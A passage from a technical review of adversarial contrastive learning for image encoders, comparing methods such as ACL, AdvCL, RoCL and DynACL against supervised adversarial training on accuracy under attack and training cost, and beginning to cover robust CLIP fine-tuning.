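Attacking the unaugmented image made a much larger difference. AdvCL had 43.51% robust and 74.22% standard accuracy when the attack perturbed the two augmented views and the loss also included their clean versions. Attacking the unaugmented image instead added more than six points of robust accuracy and almost six of standard accuracy. This fits the later finding that training with attacks on heavily augmented images prepares an encoder poorly for attacks on ordinary images.

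#### Labels from clusters

AdvCL gets its cluster labels from k-means, as DynACL++ does, but makes them before pretraining, using a second encoder's vectors. Fan and colleagues used a SimCLR encoder trained on ImageNet and clustered the photographs five times, into 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500 groups. Each set of groups has its own linear classifier during pretraining. If the groups roughly match the real classes, learning to predict them under attack should create the margin that the contrastive loss does not guarantee.

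AdvCL's robust accuracy depended less on how the linear classifier was trained than ACL's or RoCL's did. Under PGD, it was 50.45% with a standard linear classifier and 52.01% with an adversarially trained one, a difference of 1.56 points, compared with 2.53 for ACL and 3.57 for RoCL. With a standard linear classifier, AdvCL led ACL by 7.58 points under PGD but by only 3.44 points under AutoAttack (42.57% against 39.13%).

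#### How much does ImageNet contribute?

The ImageNet encoder was trained without labels, but on many extra photographs that ACL and RoCL did not use. For a fairer comparison, Luo and colleagues reran AdvCL with cluster labels from an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 42.57% to 37.46%, slightly below the 37.62% they measured for ACL. On CIFAR-100, the same change lowered it from 19.78% to 15.45%.

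That result is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which includes a similar test under PGD. All the figures are for CIFAR-10 with a standard linear classifier:

| Experiment | Source of the cluster labels | Standard | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | ImageNet encoder, five sortings | 80.85% | 50.45% | 42.57% |
| Fan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 encoder, ten groups | 80.34% | 50.10% | – |
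| Fan and colleagues | No cluster labels | 77.73% | 48.89% | – |
| Luo and colleagues | CIFAR-10 encoder | 73.23% | – | 37.46% |

In the original tests, it hardly mattered whether the cluster labels came from ImageNet or CIFAR-10. The difference in attacks cannot explain why the rerun disagrees, because standard accuracy, which is measured without an attack, also differs by about seven points. On clean images, the rerun was 4.5 points less accurate than the original version without cluster labels. Losing the ImageNet encoder therefore cannot fully explain the drop, and some other setting in the rerun probably differed. Testing the original CIFAR-10 version with AutoAttack would show how much AdvCL gains from the extra photographs.

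The choice of labels matters less after adversarial full fine-tuning, where Luo and colleagues report 48.58% accuracy under AutoAttack with the CIFAR-10 labels and 49.97% with the ImageNet ones. AdvCL also took them much longer to train, at 105 hours on one graphics card compared with about 33 for ACL and 30 for DynACL++.

### Robust classifiers from a few hundred labels

If pretraining supplies most of what a robust classifier needs, a handful of labels should be enough to finish it. Jiang and colleagues tested this with ACL on CIFAR-10, using labels for 10% or just 1% of the training images. At 1%, that is 500 photographs. Their routine has three stages:

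1. Pretrain the encoder with ACL on all the images, without labels.
2. Fine-tune a copy on the few labelled images with ordinary training, and use it to predict labels for all the others.
3. Return to the pretrained encoder and train it adversarially on every image, using the true labels where they exist and the predicted ones elsewhere.

The comparison methods were Selfie, the patch-filling task, in the same routine, and UAT++, an earlier semi-supervised method without pretraining. Standard accuracy comes first and robust accuracy under PGD second:

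| Labels | UAT++ | Selfie | ACL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.79% / 50.43% | 72.16% / 50.37% | 76.66% / 51.09% |
| 1% | 41.88% / 30.46% | 53.54% / 37.75% | 75.66% / 50.67% |

With 10% of the labels, ACL, Selfie and UAT++ were about equally robust. With 1%, Selfie and UAT++ lost between 12 and 29 points on each measure, while ACL lost one point or less. The predicted labels explain most of this difference, because a network trained adversarially on mostly wrong labels cannot become accurate, even if the attacks used in training are good. ACL's predicted labels were 86.73% correct across the training set, compared with 46.75% for Selfie and 37.67% for UAT++.

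So the benefit may come less from robust pretraining than from good ordinary representations. The second stage uses no attacks, and SimCLR's representations are at least as accurate on clean images as ACL's robust ones. A useful control would take the predicted labels from a plain SimCLR encoder and start the adversarial stage from random weights. Jiang and colleagues compared ACL only with UAT++ and Selfie in this setting, so we don't know how much ACL's adversarial pretraining contributes.

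The result itself has held up under stronger attacks. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, which lowered ACL's robust accuracy by about five points compared with PGD:

| Method | Standard, 1% of labels | AutoAttack, 1% of labels | Standard, 10% of labels | AutoAttack, 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 74.76% | 45.65% | 75.14% | 45.47% |
| DynACL++ | 76.77% | 46.95% | 78.34% | 48.56% |

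ACL gained nothing in robustness from ten times as many labels, while DynACL++ gained 1.61 points.

### STL-10 and the value of unlabelled images

On CIFAR-10, researchers create the shortage of labels by hiding most of them. STL-10 has the shortage built in, since only 5,000 of its 105,000 training images have labels. Luo and colleagues report these results for a standard linear classifier:

| Method | Standard | AutoAttack |
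|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 49.38% | 29.21% |
| RoCL | 78.19% | 26.51% |
| ACL | 71.21% | 33.24% |
| AdvCL, without ImageNet | 72.11% | 45.26% |
| DynACL | 69.67% | 46.59% |
| DynACL++ | 70.93% | 47.21% |

DynACL++ beats supervised adversarial training by 18 points under AutoAttack and by more than 21 on clean images. On CIFAR-10, where both could use the same images, the two were about equally robust. The difference between these results is most likely due to the amount of data. Supervised adversarial training has only 500 labelled photographs per class, which is clearly too few, since the network classifies fewer than half of the clean test images correctly. Label-free pretraining can use about twenty times as many images in total.

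The comparison therefore shows the value of unlabelled images more than that of a contrastive loss. A semi-supervised method such as UAT++ would be a fairer baseline, since it could use the same images by predicting labels for them. Its performance is hard to predict because STL-10 has labels for about 5% of its training images, between the 10% at which UAT++ matched ACL's robustness on CIFAR-10 and the 1% at which it fell 20 points behind.

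But extra images alone are not enough. RoCL had the highest standard accuracy in the table but was less robust than the supervised network. AdvCL was 12 points more robust than ACL here, though it was no better than ACL in the same researchers' CIFAR-10 rerun. This is another reason to doubt that AdvCL depends entirely on ImageNet.

### Moving an encoder to another dataset

In all these tests, the encoder had pretrained on images like those in the final task. A harder test is to freeze it and train a linear classifier on a different dataset. Kim and colleagues did this with RoCL in both directions between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Set beside their results without a change of dataset, the figures are as follows, with robust accuracy under PGD:

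| Encoder trained on | Classifier trained and tested on | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 83.71% | 40.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.93% | 18.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 56.13% | 19.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 45.84% | 15.33% |

On CIFAR-10, the encoder from the other dataset kept 88% of the standard accuracy but only 46% of the robust accuracy. Evidently, an encoder's features can separate new classes on clean images without enough margin to withstand perturbations. On CIFAR-100, about four fifths of both accuracies remained. Kim and colleagues do not explain this difference.

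The RoCL paper presents its transfer results as a success because RoCL did better than an earlier supervised method that used a larger network. RoCL's lead in robust accuracy was 3.70 percentage points when moving to CIFAR-100 but only 0.92 when moving to CIFAR-10. The supervised figures come from the earlier method's paper, so differences in the attacks could account for the smaller lead.

Fan and colleagues ran a broader comparison, moving encoders from both CIFAR datasets to STL-10 and testing them with AutoAttack. The first two result columns are for a standard linear classifier and the last two for adversarial full fine-tuning:

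| Pretraining | From CIFAR-10, linear | From CIFAR-100, linear | From CIFAR-10, full | From CIFAR-100, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 22.26% | 19.54% | 33.10% | 29.18% |
| RoCL | 18.65% | 12.39% | 29.40% | 27.55% |
| ACL | 25.29% | 21.75% | 32.50% | 28.68% |
| AdvCL | 25.74% | 20.86% | 34.70% | 30.51% |

With a frozen encoder, ACL and AdvCL transferred slightly better than supervised training, and RoCL transferred worse. After full fine-tuning, ACL was marginally behind the supervised network and AdvCL was one to two points ahead. However, AdvCL's cluster labels in these tests came from the ImageNet encoder, which was trained on a wider range of photographs than either CIFAR dataset contains. The evidence that robustness learned without labels transfers better than supervised robustness is therefore weak.

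All the encoders did better on STL-10 when they were pretrained on CIFAR-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with STL-10. But no frozen encoder exceeded 26%, whereas DynACL++ reached 47.21% in separate experiments on STL-10 itself. When unlabelled images from the new task are available, pretraining on them seems much better than reusing a robust encoder trained on another dataset.

### Defending a public encoder once for many tasks

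Many developers download an encoder that someone else trained without attacks, and an attacker can download it too. Lei and colleagues designed ZePAD, a February 2026 defence with separate encoders for clean and attacked images, for this situation. They aim to tune it once and then use it for several tasks.

In the main tests, the attacker knows the public encoder's training method and data but not the final task, and uses that encoder to build perturbations of up to 10/255. Most of this literature assumes a stronger attacker, who follows the gradients of the complete, defended network, so the robust accuracies below are not comparable with those for PGD or AutoAttack.

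When ZePAD fine-tunes its two robust encoders, an extra loss term keeps the distances between perturbed images similar to the distances between their clean originals. The clean encoder learns only from the developer's own images. Each of the three has a classifier, whose confidence sets its weight in the final answer. If m is the highest probability that a classifier gives to any class, its weight is proportional to

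$$m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$$

If the clean encoder's classifier has 90% confidence and the other two have 50% each, the first gets about three quarters of the total weight.

The tests cover eleven public encoders with the ResNet-18 architecture, trained by different self-supervised methods. These are their average robust accuracies when the public encoders came from CIFAR-10:

| Final task | No defence | ZePAD tuned on the final task | ZePAD tuned on CIFAR-10 |
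|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 52.03% | 73.13% | 73.19% |
| Animals-10 | 54.22% | 88.46% | 73.94% |
| ImageNet-20 | 33.15% | 62.48% | 51.34% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 17.22% | 74.93% | 55.00% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 13.11% | 86.97% | 59.47% |

Tuning once on CIFAR-10 helped on every task, but the protection carried over better to some tasks than others. Compared with tuning on the task itself, robust accuracy was no lower on STL-10, whose classes are nearly identical to CIFAR-10's, but 27.5 points lower on house numbers.

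ZePAD's claim of "zero sacrifice" is roughly right on average. With tuning on the final task, standard accuracy fell by 0.12 points on STL-10 and rose by 0.23 points on CIFAR-10, though one encoder lost 3.83 points on CIFAR-10. Standard accuracy on house numbers rose from 66.41% to 94.59%, but that gain probably has little to do with the defence, since ZePAD includes an encoder trained on the developer's own images and the undefended version does not.

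Much of the robustness may also come from using encoders that the attacker did not target. In a test with one public encoder on Animals-10, ZePAD raised robust accuracy from 35.46% to 74.71%. The same three encoders without adversarial fine-tuning reached 59.40%, which accounts for about 60% of the gain. An attacker with access to the whole system could instead search for a perturbation that makes the clean encoder's classifier confidently wrong, and the weighting would then favour the wrong answer.

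## How does it compare with supervised adversarial training?

The answer depends first on the attack used in the test. Kim and colleagues presented RoCL as about as robust as supervised adversarial training, and the two were comparable under PGD. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, supervised adversarial training reached 44.50% robust accuracy. RoCL reached 40.27% with a standard linear classifier and 47.69% with an adversarially trained one, so an encoder trained without labels seemed able to support a more robust classifier than supervised training produced.

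With an adversarially trained linear classifier, switching to AutoAttack took RoCL from three points ahead of the supervised encoder to 17 points behind. Luo and colleagues measured 29.69% accuracy for RoCL and 47.00% for their supervised encoder. With a standard linear classifier, the AutoAttack scores were 26.12% and 46.23%.

The stronger attack explains most of this fall but probably not all of it. When Kim, Ha and colleagues retested a single RoCL encoder, changing the attack alone lowered its robust accuracy by nearly 16 points. Luo and colleagues also tested a somewhat weaker RoCL encoder, with 77.90% standard accuracy compared with 83.71% in the original paper.

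RoCL's drop is unusually large. In Luo and colleagues' tests, ACL lost 2.8 points and DynACL lost 3.4 when AutoAttack replaced PGD, which is about the usual drop for a sound PGD result. The AutoAttack results are therefore a reason to doubt RoCL's figures more than adversarial contrastive learning as a whole.

Even the original PGD results were less favourable to RoCL than the comparison with 44.50% suggests. TRADES, which also uses labels, reached 48.01% on the ResNet-18, slightly above RoCL's best result. On the larger ResNet-50, supervised adversarial training reached 46.76% and TRADES 53.49%, while RoCL's better result was 45.33%.

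### The comparison under AutoAttack

Luo and colleagues compared the main methods on a ResNet-18. Standard accuracy comes first and accuracy under AutoAttack second. The frozen encoders have a standard linear classifier:

| Training of the encoder | CIFAR-10, frozen | CIFAR-100, frozen | CIFAR-10, adversarial full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 84.35% / 46.23% | 58.98% / 23.27% | 80.23% / 48.96% |
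| RoCL | 77.90% / 26.12% | 42.93% / 8.72% | 78.51% / 45.02% |
| ACL | 79.32% / 37.62% | 45.34% / 15.68% | 82.11% / 49.46% |
| DynACL | 77.41% / 45.04% | 45.73% / 19.25% | 81.84% / 50.54% |
| DynACL++ | 79.81% / 46.46% | 52.26% / 20.05% | 81.94% / 50.31% |

The results for frozen encoders help show whether contrastive training can replace labels when training the encoder. Full fine-tuning trains the whole network on all the labels after contrastive pretraining, so those results help show whether the pretraining improves the network.

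### Can it replace labels?

On CIFAR-10, DynACL++ matches supervised adversarial training in robust accuracy but is 4.5 points less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100, it is 3.2 points behind in robust accuracy and 6.7 points behind on clean images.

The tie on CIFAR-10 also depends on the supervised baseline. DynACL++ ends with TRADES training, while the supervised baseline in the frozen comparison used plain adversarial training. After full fine-tuning with the TRADES loss, the supervised network had 80.23% standard accuracy, almost the same as the frozen DynACL++ encoder's 79.81%, and was 2.5 points more robust. This comparison seems more closely matched, although the supervised network had also received an extra round of training.

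Other researchers have obtained stronger supervised baselines with the same type of network. Bui and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 48.81% under AutoAttack with ordinary supervised adversarial training, 2.6 points above Luo and colleagues' baseline. A lead of 0.23 points over one baseline is too small to show that labels are unnecessary.

Labels seem harder to replace when there are more classes. The cluster stage raised DynACL's standard accuracy by 6.5 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.4 on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the contrastive stage had missed more class information on CIFAR-100. But the cluster stage added only 0.8 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Contrastive training compares better with supervised training when labels are scarce, as on STL-10.

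### Does it improve training with labels?

After full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the DynACL network's robust accuracy was 1.58 points higher than the supervised network's, and its clean accuracy was 1.61 points higher. Among the other contrastive methods, ACL's robust accuracy was 0.50 points higher than the supervised network's, AdvCL's was 0.38 points lower and RoCL's was 3.94 points lower.

Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned DynACL and DynACL++ slightly differently from the other methods. For these two only, they passed clean images through the network's clean normalisation set when generating attacks. Some of the 1.58-point gain may come from this difference.

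Jiang and colleagues found that ACL pretraining improved accuracy more over a random start than over a supervised one. On CIFAR-100, ACL raised standard accuracy from the random start's 49.12% to 56.77%, and robust accuracy under PGD from 23.07% to 28.33%. Selfie, the patch-filling task, gave most of the same gain in standard accuracy, reaching 54.63%, but only 24.75% robust accuracy. So some of ACL's benefit comes from pretraining of any kind, but its contrastive task seems to add robustness that Selfie does not.

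The benefit was smaller on a larger network. With a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, ACL pretraining raised TRADES's standard accuracy from 84.33% to 85.12% and its robust accuracy under PGD from 55.46% to 56.72%. The robust gain was 1.26 points, compared with 3.46 on the ResNet-18. Pretraining may add less to a larger network because the network learns more from the labels alone, but two networks are too few to establish a trend.

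RoCL's fine-tuning results are inconsistent. Kim and colleagues write that fine-tuned RoCL networks are more robust than networks trained from scratch, but their ResNet-18 figures mostly show the opposite:

| Fine-tuning loss | From scratch, PGD | After RoCL, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 44.50% | 40.77% |
| TRADES | 48.01% | 43.85% |

RoCL pretraining helped the ResNet-18 only when supervised fine-tuning also kept a contrastive loss, a combination that reached 49.66% robust accuracy. On the ResNet-50, RoCL pretraining helped ordinary adversarial training but lowered the result with TRADES from 53.49% to 45.68%.

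The fine-tuning recipe may matter as much as the pretraining. Luo and colleagues' fine-tuned RoCL network scored 45.02% under AutoAttack. None of the original ResNet-18 results without the extra contrastive loss were that high, even under PGD, a weaker attack.

### Attacks of a different kind

A stronger argument for RoCL might be that it protects against attacks it was not trained on. Such attacks could limit the perturbation's overall length (the ℓ2 norm) or the sum of its absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm), instead of the usual limit on the change to each pixel. An ℓ1 limit allows large changes to a few pixels, which the per-pixel limit forbids.

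Kim and colleagues tested both kinds with PGD. All the networks here are ResNet-18s that had met only the per-pixel budget in training:

| Training | ℓ2, 0.25 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 7.84 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 72.26% | 59.26% | 66.74% | 55.74% |
| RoCL, standard linear | 66.39% | 63.82% | 79.21% | 76.17% |
| RoCL, then supervised adversarial fine-tuning | 68.64% | 56.25% | 65.16% | 56.07% |

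With a frozen encoder, RoCL did better on three of the four tests, by more than 20 points at the larger ℓ1 budget. These budgets are fairly small overall, since changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74 and an ℓ1 norm of about 96. But an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 12 could concentrate its changes, turning 12 colour values from fully dark to fully bright.

RoCL loses 17 points of accuracy as the ℓ2 budget rises from 0 to 0.25 but, oddly, fewer than three more as it rises to 0.5. Supervised adversarial training loses nine points and then 13. RoCL's pattern could be real, but it would also appear if PGD failed to use the larger budget well. PGD overstated RoCL's robustness by nearly 16 points under the per-pixel budget, so RoCL's 4.6-point lead at the larger ℓ2 budget could easily vanish under a stronger attack. Its ℓ1 lead is larger and harder to dismiss.

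Luo and colleagues' AutoAttack results do not settle how adversarial contrastive learning compares with supervised adversarial training, because they cover only the usual limit on how much each pixel can change. AutoAttack with ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits would be a better test.

Another result suggests treating the RoCL paper's figures for other attacks with caution. RoCL's accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack was 77.35%, about six points below its standard accuracy and about 37 points above its accuracy under PGD. If the two attacks had the same budget, the Carlini–Wagner attack missed many adversarial examples that PGD found.

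Fine-tuning removed the advantage on the ResNet-18, as the last row shows, but not on the ResNet-50. There, the fine-tuned RoCL network had 79.22% accuracy at the larger ℓ1 budget, compared with 52.45% for supervised training. Kim and colleagues do not explain the difference.

RoCL was 66.76% accurate on adversarial examples made against a separate supervised network, and TRADES was 60.73% accurate. RoCL's lead comes from its higher standard accuracy, because the attack lowered both networks' accuracy by about the same amount, 17 points for RoCL and 16 for TRADES.

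Jiang and colleagues tried 19 further types of attack and found that ACL improved average accuracy by 2.42 points over Selfie pretraining, with a slight loss only on Gaussian noise. This comparison does not show whether ACL handles unfamiliar attacks better than supervised training does.

### Long training runs

Supervised adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, which contrastive methods seem to avoid. After a certain point, further training keeps improving robustness on the training images but reduces it on new ones. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the supervised network began to overfit soon after epoch 100 and eventually lost about 12 points of robust accuracy on the test images, while DynACL kept improving through 2,000 epochs.

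The reason may be that the contrastive task is harder to memorise. A supervised network can learn the label of each training photograph, whereas a contrastive network must match new pairs of views against a changing set of negatives. Luo and colleagues do not test this explanation. DynACL's weakening augmentation is probably not the reason, because ACL also improved throughout training with augmentation that stayed strong.

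DynACL avoids overfitting, which makes it easier to train for a long time but does not make the final network more robust than a supervised one that stopped early. Supervised training has labels, so researchers can track robust accuracy on held-out images and keep the best version of the network. Comparisons should use that version, because comparing both methods after 1,000 epochs would put supervised training at a disadvantage.

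### What the training costs

Contrastive methods need those long runs, which makes them expensive. Luo and colleagues measured training times on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Fang and colleagues reported the time for 3SAT separately:

| Method | Hours on one GPU |
|---|---|
| ACL | 32.7 |
| AdvCL | 105.0 |
| DynACL | 29.4 |
| DynACL++ | 30.3 |
| 3SAT | 14.28 |

DynACL takes less time than ACL because the stop-gradient operation saves some computation, and the cluster stage of DynACL++ adds less than an hour. 3SAT attacks one image, while ACL attacks two views. By the count used earlier, 3SAT needs roughly nine passes per image instead of 14, which would reduce ACL's time to about 21 hours. The rest of the difference between their times may come from the hardware or the code.

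Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection*, timed both kinds of training on RTX A5000 GPUs. On CIFAR-10, ACL took 42.8 hours before any fine-tuning, about eight times as long as supervised adversarial training (5.2 hours) or TRADES (5.5 hours). Most of the difference comes from ACL training for more epochs, since each of its epochs requires only slightly more passes than an epoch of supervised training with ten attack steps.

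Faster forms of supervised training widen the gap. Fast adversarial training (Fast-AT) uses one attack step instead of several, and free adversarial training (Free-AT) gets the attack's gradient from the same backward pass that updates the weights. Xu and colleagues report these results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a standard linear classifier on the two contrastive encoders:

| Method | Training time | Standard | AutoAttack |
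|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 25 minutes | 86.20% | 41.04% |
| Free-AT | 1.9 hours | 84.18% | 45.14% |
| ACL | 42.8 hours | 78.87% | 39.19% |
| DynACL | 42.9 hours | 75.39% | 45.05% |

Fast-AT was more robust than ACL after about a hundredth of the training time. Free-AT was as robust as DynACL and nearly nine points more accurate on clean images, and it took less than a twentieth of the time to train. For a single task with plenty of labels, contrastive pretraining is a poor use of computation unless the small gain after full fine-tuning justifies the extra training time.

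Reusing an encoder spreads its training time over several tasks. If each new task would otherwise take 5.2 hours of supervised training, ACL's 42.8 hours would save time only from the ninth task, or from the 23rd if the alternative were Free-AT, even if fine-tuning took no time. The encoder would also have to transfer well, and the earlier results show that frozen robust encoders lose much of their robustness on unfamiliar datasets.

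### Training on a selected part of the data

Training time depends largely on the number of images attacked, so attacking fewer images saves time. Xu and colleagues do this with robustness-aware coreset selection (RCS), which selects a small, informative part of the training set, called a coreset. Unlike earlier selection methods, RCS does not need labels.

RCS looks for training images that will make the encoder's output more stable under attack. It measures instability on a small, separate set of unlabelled images. For an image x, the measure is

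$$\ell_{\mathrm{RD}}(x) = \max_{x'\in B(x,\epsilon)} d\left(z(x'), z(x)\right)$$

Here z is the projection head's output, B(x, ε) is the set of images within the attack budget, and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two outputs define the same probabilities and grows the more they differ. PGD approximates the maximum.

Training with RCS then works as follows:

1. Train on the whole dataset for the first 100 epochs.
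2. Compute the gradient of the contrastive loss for each training batch, g_m, and the gradient of the instability measure on the separate images, g_U.
3. Select the batch with the highest score, take a trial training step on it with a copy of the network, and recompute g_U.
4. Repeat the third step until the selected batches make up the chosen share of the data.
5. Train the real network on these batches for 20 epochs, then make a new selection.

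The score of a batch is

$$\eta\, g_U^{\top} g_m$$

where η is the size of the trial step. A step on batch m changes the weights by −ηg_m, so to a first approximation it lowers the instability by this score. The highest score goes to the batch whose training step should stabilise the encoder most.

To save time, RCS computes these gradients only for the projection head and uses three attack steps instead of five during selection. It also chooses whole batches of 512 images, so a coreset of 20% of CIFAR-10 consists of 19 of about 98 batches.

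Xu and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse this batch-by-batch search can be than choosing the best possible subset, but the limit is loose because the excess it allows grows with the number of selected images. Even with the most favourable constants, if the search selects 10,000 images and the lowest achievable total instability is close to zero, the limit allows the actual total to be nearly 3,700 higher. If instability is measured on 1,000 separate images, this would be almost 3.7 per image, a very large divergence. The experiments are better evidence that the method works.

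These are their CIFAR-10 results for ACL with a standard linear classifier:

| Training data after the first stage | Hours | Standard | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 42.8 | 78.87% | 39.19% |
| Random 20% | 11.8 | 72.01% | 29.87% |
| RCS, 20% | 13.0 | 75.96% | 37.21% |
| RCS, 20%, after 300 epochs on all images | 19.6 | 78.18% | 39.01% |

RCS cut training time by 70% and lowered robust accuracy by two points. The random subset saved about one hour more but lowered robust accuracy by over nine points, so how the subset is selected matters. Training on all the images for 300 epochs before switching to the subset recovered nearly all the lost accuracy and still took less than half the original time. For DynACL, a 20% coreset reduced training time from 42.9 to 13.1 hours and robust accuracy from 45.05% to 44.32%.

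Using a one-step attack instead failed to produce robust contrastive models. ACL trained this way took 21.7 hours and had 86.70% standard accuracy but no robustness under AutoAttack, while DynACL had only 1.02% robust accuracy. One-step attacks did work for supervised training, as the Fast-AT result shows, so techniques that speed up supervised training do not necessarily transfer to contrastive training.

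Coreset selection makes adversarial contrastive learning faster, but it is still slower than supervised training. ACL takes 13 hours with a coreset, two and a half times the 5.2 hours for supervised training on all the images. Coresets can also speed up supervised methods. With half the images, RCS reduced Fast-AT's training time from 25 to 12 minutes and left its accuracy under AutoAttack unchanged at 41%, though standard accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

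The saving matters more for large datasets. Xu and colleagues estimate that training a WideResNet-28-10 with ACL on all of ImageNet, with the images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, would take 650.2 hours on four GPUs. With a 5% coreset, it took 111.8 hours, less than the 147.4 hours of ordinary contrastive training on the full set.

Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned the whole network adversarially on CIFAR-10. The version pretrained with ACL on a coreset reached 52.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the version with ordinary contrastive pretraining reached 49.71%. Robust pretraining helped, but TRADES had already reached 53.08% on a slightly larger network without any ImageNet images. ACL on the full ImageNet dataset might have done better, but Xu and colleagues thought it would take too much computation to run.

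### How strong is supervised training now?

Most comparisons in this literature use supervised baselines from 2017 to 2019, and supervised training has improved greatly since. In an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 with 60.04% robust accuracy ranked only 33rd. A WideResNet-34-10 trained on an additional 10 million synthetic images ranked just above it, with 86.68% standard and 60.27% robust accuracy.

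The best networks are much larger. CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark results, lists robust accuracies of 66.1%, 70.7% and 71.1% for three versions of WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers, each 16 times the basic width. It has about 267 million weights, compared with about 11 million in a ResNet-18. The list includes no work published after 2023, so the current record may be higher.

These figures aren't directly comparable with DynACL's 50.54%, because they come from a network about 24 times as large. A PreActResNet-18, a close variant of the ResNet-18, is a fairer comparison. *Initial Query*, a page on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces an older RobustBench table in which the PreActResNet-18 has 87.35% standard and 58.50% robust accuracy. Its accuracy is about eight points higher than fine-tuned DynACL's under attack and 5.5 points higher on clean images.

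Even that comparison is unequal, since the PreActResNet-18 had trained on 100 million synthetic images, 2,000 times as many as CIFAR-10 contains. The result may be due more to the extra data than to the training loss. 3SAT's disputed 66.79%, reached without extra images, looks even more surprising by comparison.

### What would an equal comparison require?

The most useful experiment would give every method the same images, including any synthetic ones. Contrastive pretraining could use the synthetic images without labels, and the supervised method could use them with predicted labels. If contrastive pretraining then produced a more robust network, its advantage could not come from training on more data.

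A fair comparison should give both methods the same amount of computation rather than the same number of epochs. A supervised network would overfit if trained for 1,000 epochs, so the supervised method should be allowed to use the same number of GPU-hours on a larger network, more images or a wider hyperparameter search. A second comparison could keep the network size fixed, for users who need a small network.

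Each method should also use the augmentation that suits it. Kim and colleagues gave TRADES the same strong augmentation as RoCL, which lowered TRADES's robust accuracy from 48.01% to 42.71%. Researchers should choose each method's settings through searches of equal size, judged on held-out images not used in the final test.

The differences are small enough for chance to matter. With 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about half a percentage point from the choice of images alone, and separate training runs add more variation. Running the pretraining several times for each method, not just the fine-tuning, would show whether gains like DynACL's 1.58 points are repeatable.

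The comparison should also include an ordinary contrastive encoder, pretrained without attacks and then adversarially fine-tuned with labels. In Xu and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, such an encoder came within 2.5 points of the robustly pretrained one. If it came as close under equal conditions, pretraining could provide most of its benefit without the extra computation that attacks require.

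## Does the approach work for image-text models and other kinds of data?

The encoders described so far cannot name a class until someone adds a classifier and trains it on labelled images. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021, learns from images and their captions, so it can classify a photograph without this step by comparing it with written class names.

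### How CLIP learns from captions

OpenAI trained the original CLIP models on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. An image encoder φ turns each image into a vector, and a text encoder ψ turns each caption into a vector of the same size. For image x_i with caption t_i, the loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{\exp(\cos(\varphi(x_i),\psi(t_i))/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\cos(\varphi(x_i),\psi(t_k))/\tau)}$$

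where k runs over all the captions in the batch. This is InfoNCE with captions in place of second views. The image is the anchor, its own caption is the positive, and the other captions are the negatives. CLIP adds the same kind of loss in the other direction, so each caption also has to pick out its image.

To classify a photograph, the user writes a prompt such as "A photo of a frog" for every class and picks the prompt whose vector is most similar to the photograph's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on labelled images for the task.

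Adversarial training of an image-text model perturbs the image and leaves the captions unchanged. An attack on the contrastive loss moves the image's embedding away from its own caption and towards captions of other things, which is close to the mistake a classifier would make. Captions also help group photographs without strong augmentation, since many frog photographs have captions that mention frogs. But false negatives remain, because when a batch contains two frog photographs, the loss treats each one's caption as a negative for the other.

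In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP without such training had an average zero-shot accuracy of 73.1% on 13 datasets. The first two attacks in AutoAttack reduced this to 0.0% with a budget of only 2/255. Most work on CLIP uses budgets between 1/255 and 4/255, so the scores are not comparable with the CIFAR results at 8/255.

### TeCoA: matching attacked images to class names

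Mao, Geng and colleagues proposed the first widely used remedy in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022), which they presented at ICLR in 2023. Their method, text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA), fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet. It uses the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of captions. If f_k(x) is the similarity between image x and the prompt for class k, the loss for an image of class y is

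$$L_{\mathrm{TeCoA}} = -\log\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{k} e^{f_k(x)}}$$

Adversarial training on this loss moves the perturbed image towards the prompt for its own class and away from the other 999.

The prompts' vectors stay fixed, so they act as the weights of a frozen linear classifier. TeCoA is therefore supervised adversarial training in which the text encoder supplies the classifier. Ordinary adversarial training would learn new classifier weights and break the link between images and text. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), this is why it destroys CLIP's zero-shot ability. With TeCoA, the user can still replace the ImageNet prompts with prompts for other classes.

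The original version used two PGD steps and a budget of 1/255, according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025). Mao and colleagues report that it raised robust accuracy by more than 31 points on average over ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets. In their tests, visual prompt tuning, which adapts CLIP by learning an addition to its input, worked better than fine-tuning when the loss did not use text and worse when it did.

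*Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2023) made an early criticism of TeCoA, that it had only proved effective against "extremely tiny adversarial noise". Schlarmann and colleagues later trained TeCoA with ten PGD steps and perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, which allows a harder test.

### FARE: staying close to the original encoder

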